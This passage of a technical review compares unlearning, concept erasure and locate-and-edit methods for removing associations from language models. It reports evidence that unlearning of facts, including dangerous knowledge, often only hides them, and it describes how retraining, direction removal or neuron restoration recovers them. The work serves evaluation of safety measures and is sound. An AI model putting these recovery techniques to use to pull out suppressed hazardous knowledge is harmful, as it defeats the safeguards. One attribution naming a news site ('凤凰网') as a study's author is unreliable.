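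A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Suppression is not Deletion* therefore combines probes at each layer with direct questions and other tests. In models trained to forget outdated features of programming libraries, linear probes could still distinguish outdated features from current ones.

### Retraining on other facts

Relearning tests check whether a little training brings an association back. If it does, the edit may have left most of the association in the weights, or the training may have taught it again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many tests have this problem because they add new information to the model, which then can't be distinguished from what was already there.

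Deeb and Roger designed a test to avoid the problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. If $Y$ is the correct answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

The mutual information $I$ is zero when the weights contain no information about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, a model that had truly lost the date should have the same weights, apart from random variation in training.

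Nobody can measure this directly, so the test uses a large set of facts that can't be inferred from one another:

1. Apply the unlearning method to all the facts.
2. Retrain the model on four fifths of them.
3. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining contains no information about the facts in the final test. If the model can answer those questions again, the knowledge must have survived unlearning. Deeb and Roger express the result as a recovery rate:

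$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

A model with no knowledge left can still have a recovery rate above zero, because some of its guesses will be right. If the original model scores 80 percent and guessing scores 25 percent, the rate would be 25/80, or about 0.31.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts it had learned in its original training: the years of historical events, general knowledge, and dangerous knowledge. Each retraining run used 628 facts and each test used 157. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on random wrong answers, and gradient ascent on the unwanted facts combined with ordinary training on other text. Deeb and Roger used plain-text versions of the facts for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so the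 test didn't depend on the original wording.

For every unlearning method, retraining recovered at least 88 percent of the model's original accuracy, at unlearning settings that reduced performance on other tasks by no more than 5 percent. The methods had therefore hidden most of the information without removing it. Deeb and Roger tried several learning rates and reported the one that recovered the most. This biases the figure slightly in the attacker's favor, but it suits a test of whether recovery is possible.

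They also tested invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that unlearning can look more robust for facts added this way than for facts from the original training. The fictional authors in the study by Gupta and colleagues were also added after the original training, so the link between "MacBook" and "Apple" may be harder to remove than that study's results imply.

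### Finding out how a model hides an answer

Later work supports the view that unlearning often hides knowledge rather than removing it. EMBER reduced relearning but didn't eliminate it. Shone and Dunlap concluded that most methods they tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge, and they examined individual neurons to see how.

凤凰网 describes two mechanisms that suppress answers. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disturbance that disrupts later calculations. In models trained with K-FADE and CUT, this disturbance pushed the hidden states in one main direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. In other models, including those trained with gradient ascent and NPO, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. In several models, restoring a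 few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place.

This is strong evidence that the answers were hidden, because one direction or a few dozen neurons could hardly store the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions. The argument doesn't work for a single association, because one direction could contain the entire link between "MacBook" and "Apple". Restoring that direction from the unedited model might then put the link back instead of uncovering it.

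Deeb and Roger's test must also be adapted for a single association, because one link can't be split into training and test parts. One option is to remove the links between 50 products and their makers with the same method, retrain the model on 40 of them, and test it on the other 10. The products should come from many makers, or the model could learn to answer "Apple" every time. This test would show whether the method usually removes links, but not whether a particular edit did.

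To test the MacBook edit, one can briefly train a copy of the edited model on text about MacBooks that never mentions Apple, its other products or its software. As a control, one can train a second copy on the same text with an invented laptop name in place of "MacBook". If the probability of "Apple" rises much more after "MacBook" in the first copy than after the invented name in the second, the edit probably left part of the association intact. If it rises equally in both, the text itself may have suggested "Apple".

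Even a perfect edit could fail some of these tests. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may still be able to infer a removed fact from related ones. For example, it could infer who makes the MacBook from facts about macOS. An edit that keeps such related facts can't meet Deeb and Roger's definition, which applies only to facts that can't be guessed from the others.

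Passing a relearning test shows only that the training used in the test didn't restore the association. More training or better-chosen text might still restore it, and some methods are designed to make a model harder to retrain without removing the association.

### Tests to run before calling an association removed

1. Compare the probability of "Apple" after "MacBook" and after "laptop", on the original prompts and on paraphrases that played no part in the edit.
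2. Ask open and multiple-choice questions, and compare the probabilities of the full answers even when the model refuses.
3. Have another model rewrite the questions repeatedly, and make the same number of attempts with an invented product to measure lucky guesses.
4. Train linear and nonlinear probes on other products, using sentences that the eraser has never seen, and apply them to "MacBook" at several layers.
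5. Retrain the edited model briefly on related text that leaves out the link, with an invented name as a control, and repeat the first two tests.

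## Choosing between erasure and locate-and-edit

Removing a word association falls somewhere between concept erasure and model editing. Model editing replaces one fact or behaviour with another, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out. Removing an association targets one word, as an edit does, but doesn't need a new answer to replace the old one.

| Method | What it removes | Data needed | Permanent in the weights? | What it guarantees | Typical side effect |
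|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-vector projection | The part of one word's vector that points towards the related term | Vectors for the two words, and for a comparison word to set the base rate | Yes, in the word's own vectors | A dot product of zero with the related term | Weakens links to other words that overlap with the related term |
| Closed-form erasure of hidden states (LEACE) | Everything a linear probe could use to predict a labelled concept | Many labelled examples, plus general text | Yes if merged into a layer, no if applied only at chosen words | No linear probe beats a constant guess on the fitting data | Removes the concept from other words too |
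| Locate-and-edit (ROME, MEMIT) | One layer's usual output for the target word | A few prompts with a desired result, plus general text | Yes | The layer returns the new value for that word's key, exactly in ROME and approximately in MEMIT | Corrupts other facts about the same word |
| Feature editing (PISCES, EMBER) | Chosen features in the weights or embeddings | A set of features, or text from which to compute them | Yes | Nothing | Damages knowledge of similar subjects |
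| Fine-tuning (ELM, RMU, CRISP) | Whatever distinguishes the texts to forget from the texts to keep | Both sets of texts | Yes | Nothing | Spoils answers on neighbouring topics, and often only hides the knowledge |

Each guarantee in the table covers a vector inside the model. None of them covers the text the model goes on to write.

### What the two closed forms share

LEACE and ROME both use a covariance matrix to decide how strongly to act on a given vector. If $q$ is the covariance between the hidden states and the label, and $k_*$ is the key of the target word, the strengths are

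$$t(x) = \frac{q^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{q^\top \Sigma^{-1} q}, \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

LEACE subtracts $t(x)\,q$ from the hidden state, and ROME adds $s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*)$ to the layer's output. The matrix $C$ plays the same role for keys as $\Sigma$ does for hidden states, except that $C$ is computed without subtracting the mean. Suppose both matrices have 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $q$ and $k_*$ are both $(0.4, 0.2)$. Then $t(x)$ and $s(k)$ are each 1.25 times the first coordinate of their input plus 2.5 times the second, but LEACE measures the coordinates from the mean.

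Both methods rely more on the second coordinate because it varies less in ordinary text. This keeps LEACE's edit small. It also helps keep ROME's edit from erasing unrelated knowledge, an effect that *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) attributes to $C$.

The difference is easiest to see when both methods edit the same MLP output matrix $W$. With $b = \Sigma^{-1}q / (q^\top\Sigma^{-1}q)$, and leaving out a constant, the new matrices are

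$$W_{\text{LEACE}} = W - q\,(W^\top b)^\top, \qquad W_{\text{ROME}} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Both updates have rank one. The column vector ($q$ for LEACE, $\Lambda$ for ROME) determines how the output changes, and the row vector determines which inputs trigger the change. ROME changes the output for inputs that resemble the key for "MacBook". LEACE changes it for any input where the layer would output something about Apple, so it affects "iPhone" as well. ROME can also write any new value, whereas LEACE can only remove $q$.

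*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) proves that multiplying the weights by a LEACE matrix removes the covariance while keeping the squared error as small as possible. The proof assumes that the trained layer was already a least-squares fit from keys to values, which is only approximately true of a real model.

### Editors as unlearning methods

An editing method can remove a fact by replacing the answer with a refusal. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five editing methods used this way with four methods that train a model to forget. Their main test used general-knowledge questions whose answers Llama 2 7B had learned in its original training. The score is the percentage of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's reply. It was 82 before any change. The table shows the results of using each method to try to remove 40 answers.

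| Method | Questions to forget | Same questions reworded | Questions to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on kept answers | 30 | 42 | 62 |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 36 | 52 | 45 |
| ROME | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| MEMIT | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| WISE, which stores edits in a side memory | 28 | 46 | 76 |
| AlphaEdit | 8 | 14 | 69 |

AlphaEdit gave the best balance, while ROME and MEMIT left the model unable to answer anything. The damage came from making many separate edits. Because the same refusal can answer every question, Li, Wang and colleagues joined several questions into one prompt and made a single edit for each group. The next table covers 80 questions.

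| Questions per edit | Edits | ROME, forget | ROME, keep | MEMIT, forget | MEMIT, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.8 | 41.8 | 7.3 | 70.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 4.5 | 66.7 | 5.4 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 13.9 | 67.8 | 30.8 | 78.9 |
| 10 | 8 | 61.2 | 79.1 | 58.7 | 82.7 |

Merging therefore saved the answers the model was supposed to keep. Both methods worked best with groups of five. With groups of ten, the model still gave most of the answers it was supposed to forget.

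MEMIT's collapse is surprising, because Meng and colleagues had stored 10,000 facts in GPT-J with almost no loss on other facts. One possible reason is that Li, Wang and colleagues saved computing time by reducing the sample used to estimate $C$ to 1,000, and a poor estimate of $C$ protects other facts poorly. This can't explain ROME's collapse, since they left ROME's sample size at the default.

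The advantage of editors also depended on the model and the kind of knowledge. After AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 8B still scored 52 on the questions it was meant to forget. On invented contracts that Llama 2 had learned through fine-tuning, AlphaEdit lowered the score on answers the model was meant to keep from 100 to 25, whereas gradient ascent plus training on those answers left it at 80. Models learn the link between "MacBook" and "Apple" in their original training, and editors did better on that kind of knowledge. But none of these scores comes from a probe or a relearning test, so they measure only what the model stops writing.

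The wording of the refusal also affected the results. When the target was a generic "I don't know", AlphaEdit sometimes produced irrelevant text, such as a time of day. Li, Wang and colleagues then had the model write its own refusal for each question, naming the thing asked about. In a test with 20 questions, this lowered AlphaEdit's score on reworded questions from 21 to 10, where lower is better, but it also lowered the score on answers meant to be kept from 74 to 70.

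### When a definition changes but its instances don't

A word association is often looser than a single fact, so it matters whether an edit affects more than the sentence it targets. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* with ConceptEdit, a benchmark of 452 concepts and 8,767 instances. Each edit replaces one concept's definition with another's. For example, if "publisher" is given the definition of a sports league, the model should stop classing Victoria University Press as a publisher.

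The table shows results for new definitions taken from the same broad category. The first column of figures gives the share of the new definition's tokens that the model predicted correctly. The second gives the net share of cases in which the model stopped assigning an instance to the edited concept.

| Model and method | New definition (%) | Instances that followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.7 |
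| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 92.5 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 91.2 | 30.8 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 96.5 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 95.2 | 16.8 |

Fine-tuning taught the models to reproduce a new definition but changed almost nothing else. ROME and MEMIT had some effect on instances, but at least two thirds didn't change to match the new definition. The high scores for definitions also overstate success, because the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one. When Llama 2 wrote definitions freely after ROME edits, GPT-4 judged 202 of the 452 closer to the new definition and 184 closer to the old one. The number judged closer to the new definition was 366 after fine-tuning and 264 after MEMIT.

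*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that ROME's success and the model's general abilities both fell faster with repeated edits to concepts than to facts, and were already very low after 100 concept edits. Anyone editing "MacBook" should therefore test "MacBook Air" and "MacBook Pro" separately, and have the model write whole sentences as well as measure the probability of the next word.

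### Both families on the same stereotype

No published study appears to have applied both LEACE and a standard editor such as ROME or MEMIT to the same association. The closest evidence comes from two papers on how strongly language models associate job titles with "he" or "she".

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, compared MEMIT with a projection written into the weights. They gave LLaMA 7B prompts such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and measured $y$, the probability of "he" minus that of "she". People had already rated each word from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for stereotype ($x_s$) and once for factual gender ($x_f$), which is high for a word like "king". The researchers then fitted

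$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b_0$$

A good edit should bring $a_s$ to zero and leave $a_f$ unchanged. DAMA finds the directions that link job titles to pronouns and projects them out of the output matrices of nine MLP layers. MEMIT and LoRA fine-tuning instead used a randomly chosen pronoun as the target. The test professions were not used in the edits.

| LLaMA 7B | Stereotype effect, $a_s$ | Factual effect, $a_f$ | Perplexity |
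|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.235 | 0.320 | 26.1 |
| MEMIT | 0.209 | 0.282 | 26.1 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.144 | 0.261 | 51.1 |
| DAMA | −0.005 | 0.038 | 28.9 |

MEMIT did little because it changes the output only for particular keys, and a new job title has a different key. DAMA removed the stereotype but also 88 percent of the effect of factual gender, so the model could barely use the fact that a king is a man.

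*Dual Debiasing*, by the same team, replaces DAMA's way of finding directions with LEACE. It also introduces 2DAMA, which leaves alone the directions that carry mostly factual gender. The comparison doesn't include MEMIT or ROME.

| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype effect, $a_s$ | Factual effect, $a_f$ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 |
| DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 |
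| 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 |

LEACE made almost no difference here, though it removed the need to choose the number of directions in advance. With 2DAMA, the model kept 64 percent of the factual effect but also 49 percent of the stereotype, even though the edit removed about 99 percent of the covariance with the stereotype in each of the 12 layers it changed. The remaining stereotype presumably reaches the output through other layers, through attention or in a nonlinear form. Nearly perfect erasure inside a layer can therefore produce a much smaller change in behaviour.

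Two other comparisons involve an editor but not LEACE. In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues found that LoRA did better than MEMIT on Pythia models in tests that used new, more complex sentences and strictly limited any other change. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to produce weight updates and compared it with INLP, the repeated projection method. They measured how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, where 50 percent is ideal. For gender in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 72.3 percent before editing, 68.2 after INLP and 49.2 after BiasEdit. However, the model's score for preferring sensible words to nonsensical ones fell by 13.4 points with BiasEdit and by 1.4 with INLP. BiasEdit also had an advantage in this comparison because it computed its updates from the test sentences themselves.

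*Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, a project page that names no associated paper, describes a smaller experiment comparing erasers on the vision model CLIP. The images varied independently in layout, shape and stroke, so the researchers could tell whether removing one property damaged another. INLP lowered the accuracy of probes, but the network still classified the images well. RLACE, which trains a projection against a classifier, lowered both probe accuracy and the network's classification accuracy.

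The page attributes INLP's failure to redundant pathways in the network. For layout and shape, two of the three properties, the explanation may be simpler. Each had three values, and the means of three classes can differ along two directions, but INLP removed only one. The experiment included no language model and no locate-and-edit method, so it has little bearing on the choice between the two families.

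### One fact-like link: MacBook and Apple

A locate-and-edit method is the best one to try first for removing the link between "MacBook" and "Apple". The link runs from "MacBook" to "Apple", and an edit to the key at "MacBook" targets only that word and that direction. LEACE would need many labelled products and, once merged into the weights, would also affect "iPhone".

MEMIT's formula suits the job better than ROME's because it accepts prompts whose completions should stay the same, such as "The MacBook weighs". AlphaEdit is an alternative if the facts it protects include plenty about MacBooks. The edited model should use the associated word at its base rate in ordinary prose and answer direct questions with a refusal that names the MacBook. The edit should cover several wordings with as few separate edits as possible.

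Both words are very common, which is a reason for caution. *The Curse of Popularity* (2024) found that deleting facts about popular entities with ROME had catastrophic side effects. Those experiments used models trained on graphs of entities and relations, so the effect may be smaller in an ordinary language model, but the finding is still relevant to a word with as many connections as "MacBook".

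The edit may fix "The MacBook is a product of" but leave "She opened her MacBook and" unchanged. If so, one can also subtract an Apple feature from the embedding of "MacBook", as EMBER does, starting at low strength. It makes sense to do this before computing the MEMIT update, because changing the embedding changes the keys in every later layer.

### A diffuse stereotype: nurse and "she"

Closed-form erasure written into the weights is the better choice for a stereotype, because the same tendency affects hundreds of job titles and MEMIT's edits hardly carried over to new titles. *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (2024) tested seven editing methods on stereotypes, but covered only biases that are explicit in a sentence. Erasure can also remove many directions at once, which suits how stereotypes are stored. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that in Llama 2 13B,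 the stereotype was spread thinly over many directions, while factual gender was encoded in a few directions with high covariance.

Plain LEACE would also remove too much factual gender information, so the eraser should protect words such as "king" and "queen". 2DAMA does this with 13 such pairs while removing the stereotypes attached to 219 job titles. SPLINCE, the version of LEACE that preserves a chosen covariance, imposes the same condition more exactly, and Holstege and colleagues found that it did better than earlier methods on two tests of gender bias. The middle to upper layers are sensible places to edit, since causal tracing in LLaMA 7B showed that they carry less factual gender information than the early ones.

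Removing the association between "nurse" and "she" can leave "he" as the default. LLaMA 7B favoured "he" overall even after the regression accounted for stereotype and factual gender ($b_0$ was 0.072), so a test should check the balance between the pronouns as well as the gap between "nurse" and other jobs. A multilingual model also needs prompts in each language. Fitting 2DAMA on English prompts in a translation model reduced the stereotype gap only from 30.5 to 28.5 points in German and from 26.3 to 21.2 in Czech.

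If the aim is to change the association for "nurse" and no other job title, the task is closer to the MacBook case, and a locate-and-edit method is reasonable again.

### One sense of an ambiguous word

For "Harry", the right method depends on how well the model separates the wizard from the prince at the position of the edit. One can check this before editing by computing $k_*$ from sentences about the wizard, then calculating the strength $s(k)$ for sentences about Prince Harry at several middle layers. If the values are close to zero at some layer, ROME or MEMIT can edit the wizard there with almost no effect on the prince. If they are close to one, the edit will also change the prince, whatever new value is chosen.

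When the keys overlap that much, the next thing to try is an eraser applied only at the name and centred on the average hidden state of the other Harrys. It uses labelled examples of both senses, so it can find a direction that separates them even if they have a lot in common. The eraser runs as a separate step, so it doesn't suit a model whose weights other people will download.

If the change has to be in the weights, the remaining option is to train on paired texts, as CRISP does. This is also the option most likely to hide the link without removing it, so it most needs the relearning test. When a sentence opens with "Harry" and no earlier word identifies him, any of these edits can only lower the probability of "Potter" for all Harrys or leave the prediction unchanged.
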